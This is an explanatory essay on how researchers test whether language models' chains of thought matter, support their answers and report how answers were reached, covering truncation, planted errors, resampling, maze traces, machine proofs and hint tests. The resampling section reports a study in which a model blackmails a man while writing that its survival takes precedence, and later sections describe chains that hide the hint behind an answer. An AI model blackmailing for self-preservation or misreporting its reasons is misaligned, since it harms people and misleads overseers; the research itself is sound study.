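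Suppose a model computes 17 × 23 as 340 + 51 = 391, then checks the result as 230 + 161 = 391. Altering the check might lower the probability of 391 only from 0.98 to 0.96, a necessity of 0.02, because the first derivation is still there. If the first derivation is already wrong, altering the check might lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.10, a sufficiency of 0.60. Someone who measured only necessity would conclude that the check had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues average the absolute values of the two effects, which gives a score of 0.31 here.

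### Cutting the chain short

The simplest intervention is to stop the model partway through its chain and make it answer immediately, for instance by adding "Therefore, the final answer is". If the model gives the same answer as it did after the full chain, the answer didn't depend on the remaining steps.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in 2023. They also planted mistakes in the chain, reworded its steps and replaced it with filler text. They found that dependence on the chain varied widely between tasks, and that larger models often depended on it less. Most later work builds on their methods, but their models lacked the training that produces today's long chains.

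Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined the cut with a planted error. They altered one step, removed everything after it, and measured the margin by which the model preferred the correct answer to its closest rival:

effect of the step = 100 × (margin with the clean chain − margin with the altered chain) ÷ size of the margin with the clean chain

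An effect of 50 means the margin halved, and a negative effect means it grew. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on matching brackets, simple logic and school maths. In their summary, the effect peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain, and later steps contribute little. Their detailed results vary more, with peaks from 63% to 100%. For two of the three models, the effect on the logic problems peaked at the last step, so there was no late decline. The third model, Gemma-2-9B, got 99% of the logic problems right, and its margin grew by about half when the chain contained an error.

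Ye and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations when a late step in the chain has little effect on the answer. The model may not use that step, or the earlier steps may already have been enough to determine the answer. In the second case, the answer still depends on the earlier part of the chain.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make the stronger claim that many problems are effectively solved before the response begins. They had Qwen3 models continue 50 times from each point in a chain and counted how often the continuations reached the correct answer. Switching on Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode raised the proportion of chains likely to succeed from the first step onwards to 61%, up from 24%.

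However, those continuations include the rest of the reasoning. A bookkeeper who nearly always adds up columns correctly will probably get the next total right, but she still has to do the adding. To find out whether a model already has its answer, a tester has to make it answer immediately. Du and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, which reports that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This separate finding bears more directly on whether the rest of the chain matters.

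### Deleting a step

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the chains of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. They also gave the model each sentence by itself, and called a sentence sufficient if the model still reached its original answer. Their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differ enormously between models:

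| Model | Deleting a sentence changed the answer | One sentence was enough |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use the steps they write. This conclusion needs a good deal of caution. The developer of Grok-4 hasn't disclosed how its reasoning mode was trained, so they relied on the model's behavior to put it in the group without such training. It therefore can't count as evidence for their conclusion.

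Some of the other scores look wrong. On a task where the model only has to label a film review positive or negative, o4-mini recovered its answer from a single sentence only 1.6% of the time, though guessing should succeed about half the time. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on the same task when told to answer immediately. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models returned no usable label, or that the scoring program failed to read it. Basu and Chakraborty tried three formats for the immediate answers and still got scores near zero, but that doesn't explain how a model could do so much worse than guessing.

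The high figures for "one sentence was enough" also need to be compared with how often the model can answer with no chain at all. The model still has the question, and if it can answer a school maths problem without a chain, it can also answer with one sentence of the chain.

A more general weakness of deletion is that redundancy can hide a step's importance. In the example of 17 × 23, the model derived 391 twice. Deleting either derivation leaves the other, so both seem unnecessary, though deleting both might change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time. GPT-5.4's answer changed only 0.1% of the time on the film reviews, so they say it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But their formula implies *at most* 1,000 routes, and two complete routes are enough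 to reduce that rate to zero, because deleting any single step leaves at least one route intact.

### Planting an error

Altering a step tests whether the answer depends on what the step says, while keeping the chain at its full length. Zhao and colleagues added small random amounts to the numbers in chains for competition maths problems. For nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps, this changed the probability of the final answer by no more than half a percentage point on average. The same was true of about 35% of steps for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Quanta Magazine summarized this result as showing that between 30% and 60% of thinking steps had minimal causal impact.

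Some of those steps probably don't affect the answer, but a step can also get a low score while much of the later reasoning depends on it. The score is based on the answer the model gives immediately after the step. Early in a long derivation, the model may be unable to work out the final answer yet, so the probability of that answer is close to zero whether or not someone alters the step. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

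Zhao and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, gave the model the rest, and found that accuracy mostly held up. The remaining steps could still contain results that the model had reached only with the help of the removed ones. A follow-up experiment avoids this problem. They trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on shortened chains, then let it write its own for new problems. Its accuracy stayed at 88%, while the average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488. So about a third of the text was dispensable, at least for a model trained to do without it. (The paper describes this as a cut of 66%, which seems to be the share that remained.)

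Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, let the model keep writing after the error. They started with questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, removed everything after it, and had the model continue. How often this led to a wrong answer depended on how hard the questions were for the model:

| Questions | Accuracy without planted errors | Wrong answers after a planted error |
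|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu first changed numbers and operations in the school maths problems and inserted false claims or bad arguments in the others. They then swapped the two kinds of error. False claims misled the model in only 6.5% of school maths problems, while changed numbers misled it in 64.5% of the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The difficulty of the problem therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of error.

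They take this to mean that the model relies on its chain more when a task is hard for it. That may well be true, but the model gives a wrong answer only if it uses the altered step and fails to correct the error. It is likely to be worse at spotting errors on difficult tasks, so the table would look similar even if the model relied on its chains equally on every task.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) found a different pattern in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* They gave models lists of facts about invented words and asked questions that took two to six lookups to answer. They arranged the facts so that each altered step led to one particular wrong answer, and counted a step as used only if the model gave that answer. This is a much better criterion than counting any change in the answer, because altered text can disrupt a model's answer even when the model isn't using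 the step.

Researchers altered a step either by editing its text or by leaving the text alone and replacing the hidden states at that step with those from a run in which the model had written a different word there. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time when the text was edited and 76.9% of the time when the hidden states were replaced. The rate for hidden-state replacement hardly varied with the number of lookups. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, that rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, so the smaller model depended less on its steps as the problems got longer.

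Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text exaggerates how much a model depends on its steps. But replacing hidden states may be a weaker intervention, which could also explain the gap between the two methods' results. When they replaced the hidden states for the relevant fact in the prompt, which should have changed every answer, only 83% changed.

### Rewording a step

A paraphrase is a good control for planted errors because it changes the words of a step but keeps its meaning. If rewording a step changes the answer about as often as falsifying it does, the model is reacting to the edit itself or to particular words, and the result is little evidence of whether the answer depends on the step's content.

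Paraphrasing also helps test whether a chain contains a private code, like the whiteboard abbreviations in the memory-loss example, because rewording would destroy most such codes. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing made little difference, which suggests that the model didn't depend on the particular phrasing of the chains they studied. Paraphrases have to preserve small words as well as facts, since changing "about 50" to "50" can make a correct step wrong.

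### Resampling from a sentence

In all of these tests the model has to continue from text it didn't write. Resampling avoids this by going back to just before a sentence and letting the model write its own replacement and everything after it.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this 100 times for each sentence. They kept the runs in which the replacement meant something different and compared the final answers with those from 100 runs that included the original sentence:

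importance = KL(answers with a different sentence, answers with the original sentence)

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than sentences in which it calculated. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most.

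One of their problems shows why the methods can disagree. It asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model at first headed for 20, because the number has five digits and each stands for four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. A sentence like "Let me check this by converting the whole number" contains no result, so it would barely change the answer if the model had to give one immediately. But it could lead the model to do the conversion and reach 19, and the calculations that follow it would be almost routine.

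Bogdan and colleagues based their main results on 20 chains from one model with 14 billion parameters, on ten problems it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On easier problems, few sentences could make much difference to the answer. Two other methods, based on attention between sentences, gave results that correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with those from resampling, though they also suggested that sentences expressing planning or doubt mattered more than calculations.

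A model may also write the replaced idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. It applied this method to a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man over an affair. The model's chains of thought sometimes contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sounded like the motive, but they disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and the model was about as likely to blackmail him without them. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

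Macar and colleagues also tested whether it matters who writes the new text by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or by other models had little effect on the decision, while sentences that the model itself had produced at that point sometimes stopped the blackmail completely. So when an edited step has no effect, the reason may be that the text doesn't fit, and the model may still use the steps it writes itself.

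Important steps are hard to recognise by reading. In one geometry problem, Du and colleagues found two sentences in which the model wondered whether it had made a mistake. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The other led it to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. They then asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Extra training helped a lot with chains that ended in a wrong answer, but only a little with chains that ended in a right one. People might do better than these models, though the two sentences look equally important on the page.

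### An invented example

In a made-up example, a tester gives a model 100 problems and records its chain and final answer for each. She then cuts every chain in half and asks the model to answer immediately. The new answer matches the original in 70 cases. Next, she plants one error in the first half of each original chain and lets the model continue from there. This changes the answer in 20 cases.

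The 70 matches show that the model could give those answers without the second half of the chain. They don't show that it had the answers before it started, because it may have needed the first half. To check, she asks for answers with no chain. If 40 of the 70 still match, the model didn't need the chain for those 40, and it probably needed the first half for the other 30. With multiple-choice questions, she would also have to allow for matches by chance.

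Suppose a researcher plants an error in one step of each of 100 chains of thought, and 20 of the final answers change. Some of those answers depended on the altered step, but others may have changed by chance, because models usually choose tokens partly at random. She should therefore also let the model continue from the unaltered text. If 4 answers change then, the planted errors probably account for about 16 of the 20. She can't conclude that the model ignored its chain in the other 80 cases, since it may have corrected the error, found the same information in another step, or relied on a step she left alone.

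One figure is about the second half of the chain, and the other is about a single step in the first half. The same problem can count towards both if the first half determines the answer and an error there changes it, so the figures don't conflict and shouldn't be added together.

She could learn more from the same problems with a few changes:

1. Use problems on which the model does much better with a chain than without one.
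2. Choose errors that lead to a predictable answer. In the cup problem, the arrangement after the third swap is C E D A B. If she changes it to E C D A B and the model follows the altered row, it should finish with C B D E A, where the correct arrangement is E B D C A.
3. Reword the same steps without changing their meaning, and compare the results.
4. Alter steps that carry the same information separately, then together.
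5. For a few chains, resample from important sentences to see whether the model's own alternatives have the same effect as her edits.

### When the model repairs the error

Suppose the tester changes 17 × 3 = 51 to 17 × 3 = 61, and the model continues, "Wait, 17 × 3 is 51, so the total is 391." A simple score would count the altered step as having no effect, even though the model detected the contradiction and corrected it, as we'd hope someone who understands multiplication would. A model that always carried the error through to 401 would score higher on dependence despite reasoning worse.

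The model may also write 391 without mentioning the error. It might have detected the error in its hidden states or never used the step, and the text would look the same in both cases. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort such cases into silent bypasses and corrections. It classified between 4% and 89% of these continuations as silent bypasses, depending on how they worded its instructions. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on almost all of it, and they classified many of the supposed corrections as bypasses. Researchers can measure quite reliably how often a planted error leads to a wrong answer, but figures for how often models correct themselves depend heavily on the definition of a correction.

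Reasoning models often write "wait", so even an explicit "wait" may be just a habit. Testers can check by mixing planted errors with correct but oddly worded steps. A model that checks the content should object to "17 × 3 = 61" and accept "three seventeens come to fifty-one". If it objects to both about equally often, it is probably reacting to unfamiliar text. If it objects only to the errors, its answer depends on whether the steps support it. This is closer to what philosophers mean by inference than following every step would be.

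## Do the steps support the conclusion?

A step can influence an answer without being a good reason for it. Suppose a model works out 17 × 23 by writing that 17 × 20 is 350 and 17 × 3 is 41, then answers 391. If a tester changes 41 to 51 and the answer becomes 401, the answer depends on that step. But both original steps are false, and they give the right total only because the errors cancel.

The third test therefore looks at *trace validity*, which means that each step is correct and follows from the question and the earlier steps by the rules of the domain. ("Trace" is another word for a chain of thought, common where the steps record the operations of an algorithm.) Valid or invalid steps can come before a right or a wrong answer, which gives four cases:

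| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 340 and 51, so 391 | 340 and 51, so 381 |
| Invalid steps | 350 and 41, so 391 | 340 and 61, so 401 |

In the top right case, the model gets both products right but adds them wrongly. If the tester counts the addition as a step, this case moves down a row, so she has to decide beforehand where the steps end and the answer begins.

### Who checks the steps

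A formal verifier is a program that checks every step of an argument against the rules of a domain. The best known for mathematics is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Authors mark gaps in a proof with the word "sorry", so a finished proof doesn't contain that word. Lean is extremely reliable about what it checks, but someone first has to translate the argument into Lean. If the translated theorem differs slightly from the intended one, Lean will accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

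Human graders can read ordinary language and judge whether a skipped step matters, but they also miss errors and fill gaps without noticing. The main difficulty is cost. The mathematician Terence Tao, speaking in 2025 about training models on long proofs, said that you couldn't hire enough people to grade the proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

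A second language model costs little to run as a judge and can read any chain of thought. However, Sun and colleagues report that such judges tend to approve text they wrote themselves and rely on surface cues, such as words that two steps share. To counter these biases, FACT-E has the judge compare the original chain with a sabotaged continuation. In one example, a right-angled triangle DEF has its right angle at E, sin D = 0.7 and EF = 7. The original chain finds that the hypotenuse DF is 10, so DE is √51. The sabotaged continuation mistakes DE for the hypotenuse and concludes that DE is 10. Both read smoothly. The chain's score is the proportion of such comparisons in which the judge prefers the original. (Sun and colleagues call this faithfulness within the chain, but it measures validity.) A chain with a subtle error could still beat a cruder fake, so a high score doesn't prove that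 the steps are right.

Whoever does the checking, the procedure is much the same:

1. Decide what counts as a step, and leave out suggestions that the chain goes on to reject.
2. Write down which rules a step may use and how large a gap is acceptable.
3. Check the steps in order and record the first error, because later steps may only inherit it.
4. Check separately whether the answer follows from the steps.
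5. Count all four cases. Someone who checks only the chains with right answers can't tell whether validity has anything to do with getting the answer right.

### A search through a tiny maze

Checking is easiest when the steps come from a known algorithm. A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method for finding a shortest path. Here is a maze of six cells, in which a cell's coordinates are its column and row:

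| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | free | free | goal |
| Row 0 | free | start | wall |

A* keeps an *open list* of cells to explore and a *closed list* of cells it has dealt with. It gives each cell n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the number of moves from the start, and h estimates the moves left as the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. At each turn A* moves the open cell with the lowest f to the closed list ("close" in the trace) and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list ("create"). After either word, the trace gives the cell's two coordinates, then its g and h.

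| Line | f | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| create 1 0 c0 c2 | 2 | Adds the start |
| close 1 0 c0 c2 | 2 | Closes the start |
| create 0 0 c1 c3 | 4 | Adds the cell to the left |
| create 1 1 c1 c1 | 2 | Adds the cell above |
| close 1 1 c1 c1 | 2 | Closes the cell above, which has the lowest f |
| create 0 1 c2 c2 | 4 | Adds its left neighbour |
| create 2 1 c2 c0 | 2 | Adds the goal |
| close 2 1 c2 c0 | 2 | Closes the goal, so the search is over |

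The path is up, then right. "Create 1 1 c1 c1" is a valid line because the cell is free and lies next to the one just closed. Suppose a model writes "create 2 0 c1 c1" in place of the third line. That line is invalid because it adds a wall to the open list. If the rest of the output is unchanged, the path is still correct.

### Valid traces and right paths

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers to do this on 30 × 30 mazes. They took the design of a model with half a billion parameters, cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens (which left about 380 million parameters), and started from random weights. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, its A* trace and the path. One model was trained on mazes without loops, and another on mazes with randomly placed walls, where loops can occur.

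A validator then replayed each trace the models wrote. It rejected traces that, for example, referred to a wall, closed a cell that wasn't on the open list, or never reached the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues don't list a wrong cost or a failure to choose the cell with the lowest f as faults, so a trace could pass without being an exact run of A*.

On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the loop-free model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths followed a valid trace. The random-wall model's figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. The researchers conclude that right answers and valid traces show a pronounced lack of correlation.

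That is far too strong. They report validity mainly for right paths, but their count of errors makes it possible to work out the other cases. For the random-wall model, over all 5,000 test mazes of five kinds, the results come to roughly this:

| | Right path | Wrong or no path |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 39% | 1% |
| Invalid trace | 6% | 54% |

About 86% of the correct paths followed a valid trace, compared with 2% of the failures. The validator makes the difference look somewhat larger than it is, because it also rejects a trace when the model's path differs from the one the trace leads to. But those cases are under 7% of the total, and counting them all as valid traces would raise the figure for failures only to about 14%.

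Valmeekam and colleagues show that a model can find a correct path without a valid trace, and that the link between valid traces and correct paths weakens on harder problems. They trained another model on 50,000 loop-free mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, 88% of its correct paths came after valid traces. It solved only 16% of mazes with A* traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and about half of those solutions came after invalid traces.

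### Traces from the wrong maze

They then shuffled the training data, so that each maze came with its own correct path but with the trace from a different maze. These are the percentages of new mazes that the models solved, including "caves" that a random walk had dug out:

| Training mazes | Training text | Loop-free | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
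| Loop-free | Correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped traces | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did better. The swapped model did better again when the random-wall models were retrained from different initial weights. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped and recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent text matters more than meaningful text.

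It is less clear why the swapped traces help. They may give the network room for parallel computation, as rows of dots sometimes do, or learning to predict them may teach it something general, such as which cells are neighbours. In either case, the network almost certainly solved the maze in its hidden states, because training didn't reward it for putting information about the maze into the trace. These mazes evidently don't need meaningful written steps, so the result doesn't show whether meaning matters on problems that do need written steps, such as tracking cups through a long list of swaps.

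Reinforcement learning further weakened the link between valid traces and correct paths in one model. Rewarding correct paths raised the random-wall model's accuracy on its own kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the proportion of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Out of 100 mazes, the number it solved with a valid trace fell from about 46 to 39, while the number it solved with an invalid trace rose from about 11 to 50. The decline isn't inevitable, since the loop-free model's traces improved slightly, from 97% valid to 98%. The loop-free model's swapped counterpart increased its accuracy from 83.3% to 99.5% without writing a single valid trace.

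The length of a trace was also a poor guide to difficulty. On familiar mazes, the loop-free model wrote longer traces where A* needed more operations, but on random-wall mazes the relationship disappeared. The model solved five of 100 empty grids, where the path is obvious, and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that researchers should stop calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". In their view, the words are wishful, have little evidence behind them, give users false confidence and send researchers in unproductive directions.

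Besides the mazes, they cite their own work on question answering, in which existing models trained on wrong intermediate steps followed by right answers did better than models trained on right steps. They also cite another group's study, in which models learned from worked solutions full of incorrect mathematical operations and still improved a great deal.

The evidence about users is more worrying. In one experiment, people who couldn't check an answer themselves saw it alone, with the model's chain of thought, or with a summary. The extra text made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. In another, DeepSeek-R1's long chains were the best material for training a smaller model, but people rated them the least understandable.

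As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues propose to treat the tokens as additions to the prompt. For some questions there is a piece of text that makes a right answer more likely:

P(right answer | question + added text) > P(right answer | question)

On this view, training teaches the model to produce such text, which doesn't have to make sense to anyone. Subbarao Kambhampati, in Quanta Magazine, compared this process to mumbling words to jog your memory. But the inequality also holds for a valid step that the model uses as a premise. It describes what intermediate text achieves but not how, so it is compatible with both reasoning and mumbling.

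The position, which is narrower than its title suggests, is that users can't rely on any meaning they find in the tokens and should have the solution itself checked instead. This leaves room for the tokens to help, and they could sometimes be meaningful. The position also doesn't cover the commands a model sends to other software, since those have to make sense outside the model.

### Replies from OpenAI and elsewhere

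Sébastien Bubeck, who works on mathematics at OpenAI, was scathing about critical papers of this kind when Quanta interviewed him in July 2026. Apple researchers had reported that reasoning models collapse on larger puzzles. Bubeck said those results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have it. He may be right about Apple's results, but his objection doesn't apply to the maze experiments, because they didn't use those obsolete models.

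Bubeck also said that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to object to how they do it. This is reasonable when someone can check the result. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that people want the right answer for the right reason, so that they can trust the system. Her point matters most where an independent check is impossible or impractical, because the steps may be the only evidence a user has.

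Evidence from planted errors is a better reply. When a lookup was altered, Qwen3-4B usually gave the particular wrong answer that the alteration implied, so the step affected the answer as its ordinary meaning would predict. Kambhampati and colleagues say no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the solution, beyond the fact that the tokens change the probabilities of later ones. They are partly right, because the theory that a chain must carry information on serial problems doesn't require that people can read the chain.

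### From small models to large ones

The maze models were trained only on mazes, and in the swapped condition the researchers removed any relation between trace and maze before training began. A large model, by contrast, starts with what it has learned from ordinary text, including how people normally use "therefore".

Valmeekam and colleagues got quite different results when they trained a larger existing language model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces in English. On mazes with long corridors, a kind it hadn't trained on, the model solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training on paths alone. Training on correct traces worked better than training on swapped ones for all five kinds of maze. Whenever the model trained on correct traces solved a loop-free maze, its trace was valid.

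The researchers still think that their findings may carry over, because the swapped version did far better than the untrained model, which solved about 1% of loop-free mazes. But the version trained on paths alone solved 99.7% of those, slightly more than the swapped version's 98.0%, so the swapped traces contributed nothing there. (They suspect that Qwen3 had met mazes before and only needed to learn the format.)

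The small models therefore show that text can help without being valid, and that rewarding answers doesn't guarantee valid steps. The second point ought to hold for large models too if their developers reward only answers. But we can't infer from the small models how often the steps of a large one are invalid.

### Proofs that people have graded

Proofs are a better source of evidence about large models, because a grader has to read the steps. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model attempted the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to The Decoder, it worked without tools under competition time limits, and three former winners independently graded its written proofs. It solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It offered no solution to the sixth, and its developers told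 Scientific American that they saw this as progress against invented answers.

OpenAI organised this test itself, but the result suggests that a language model could already keep its steps valid over several pages. Not every model could do this; the forum post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%.

Research problems are harder to grade. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten problems from specialists. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the correctness of answers to these problems is hard to establish without expert review.

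In all these tests, the graders read the proof that the model submitted, not the chain of thought it wrote first. The figures therefore measure whether the finished proofs were valid, not how many steps in the hidden chains were sound.

### The unit-distance proof

The strongest case that a model's steps can support its conclusion came in May 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, Erdős reached

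n^(1 + C / log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this, and for decades most mathematicians agreed.

OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had proved them wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs an arrangement of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance one, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid is related to the *Gaussian integers*, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces them with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce more of these pairs.

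Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. The tools already existed, and Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new, but that doesn't affect the proof's validity. The model couldn't have copied the proof, since nobody had published it, and luck is a poor explanation for an argument that fails if one essential step fails.

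### Hundreds of manuscripts

In August OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, each with a proof written in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so Lean had checked every step.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families, because one family can include several proofs or consequences of the same result. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The next day OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719.

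The corrections show that a manuscript can look finished and still contain an invalid step. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that some results without Lean versions could have problems. The company had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs. The group objects to labs testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

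OpenAI also says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent, but it hasn't released the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland argues that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results. His doubt is about how the proofs were produced, and where Lean has checked a proof of the intended theorem, the steps are valid whoever wrote them.

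### The published proof and the unpublished chain

The model's chain of thought can go through several stages of editing before it becomes a Lean file. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI withheld the original output for the unit-distance problem and published a proof that mathematicians had rewritten. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts for the ten August results together with the model, which then translated each argument into Lean.

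Bubeck told Quanta that OpenAI had released the chain of thought for the unit-distance proof, but the released version was abridged. Quanta says two human experts rewrote it with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. The October release has summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. A summary can omit a faulty step or correct it without showing the change.

The original chain could therefore contain invalid steps that the model or an editor later repaired. It could also be full of abandoned ideas and still be valid, if the model rejected each for a good reason. Kambhampati can accept the proofs without changing his position, because he considers a proof part of the solution, and a valid solution doesn't make the tokens before it valid. When asked about the unit-distance result, he told Quanta that "we are in wondrous times", and Lean is the kind of outside check he recommends.

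A network can apparently find a path through a small maze in its hidden states while it writes nonsense, but a model probably couldn't reach a long proof in number theory without getting many intermediate results right somewhere. The chain is the obvious place to keep them. To check whether they are there, mathematicians would need the original chains, including those from problems the model failed to solve. They could then grade the steps without knowing how each attempt ended, and count how often sound steps and flawed steps each led to success or failure.

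## Do the steps report how the answer was reached?

A student copies "391" from a neighbour's exam paper as the answer to 17 × 23, then writes above it that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51. The steps are correct and support the answer, but they are a false account of how the student got it.

A language model can do something similar when its prompt contains an answer. The fourth test is therefore *faithfulness*, or whether a chain of thought reports what led the system to its answer. This matters most to people who read the chain to learn the model's reasons, such as a doctor who wants to know whether a suggested diagnosis is based on the scan or on a remark in the patient's notes.

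A chain can pass the tests that alter its steps and still be unfaithful. Suppose a model takes 391 from the prompt, works backwards to two numbers that add up to it, writes them down and then adds them. Changing one of the numbers would change the total, so the answer depends on the steps. But the text leaves out the fact that the model chose the numbers to reach 391.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what led a model to its answer, so they have nothing to compare the chain with. The hint test gets around this by supplying a cause:

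1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (C).
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains in those cases acknowledge the hint.

In an invented example, a tester asks a model 200 four-option questions with hints that always point to a wrong option. The model keeps its original answer in 120 cases, switches to the hinted option in 60, and switches to one of the other two options in 20. The chain acknowledges the hint in 24 of the 60 cases, so the model scores 24 ÷ 60, or 40%.

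Some of those 60 answers would have switched by chance, even without a hint. The 20 switches to the other options give an estimate of how many. They come to about 10 for each option, so about 10 of the switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. That leaves 50 answers that the hint changed, and a corrected score of 24 ÷ 50, or 48%. (This assumes that none of the 24 chains came from a chance switch.)

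The correction fails when hints point to the *right* answer. The tester can use these hints only on questions the model first got wrong, and a second attempt is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this effect in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those (31%) right the second time.

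That can more than double a score. If 60 of 100 wrong answers become right after a hint, and 24 of those 60 chains acknowledge it, the raw score is again 40%. But if 31 of the 100 would have become right anyway, the hint caused only about 29 of the switches, and the true score could be as high as 24 ÷ 29, or 83%. A tester can avoid most of this by asking each question several times without the hint and dropping any that the model gets right even once.

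### What hint tests have found

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early and influential experiment of this kind, "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think". In one version, the prompt began with worked examples in which the answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on a new question. Their chains of thought gave reasons for (A) based on the question's content and did not mention the pattern.

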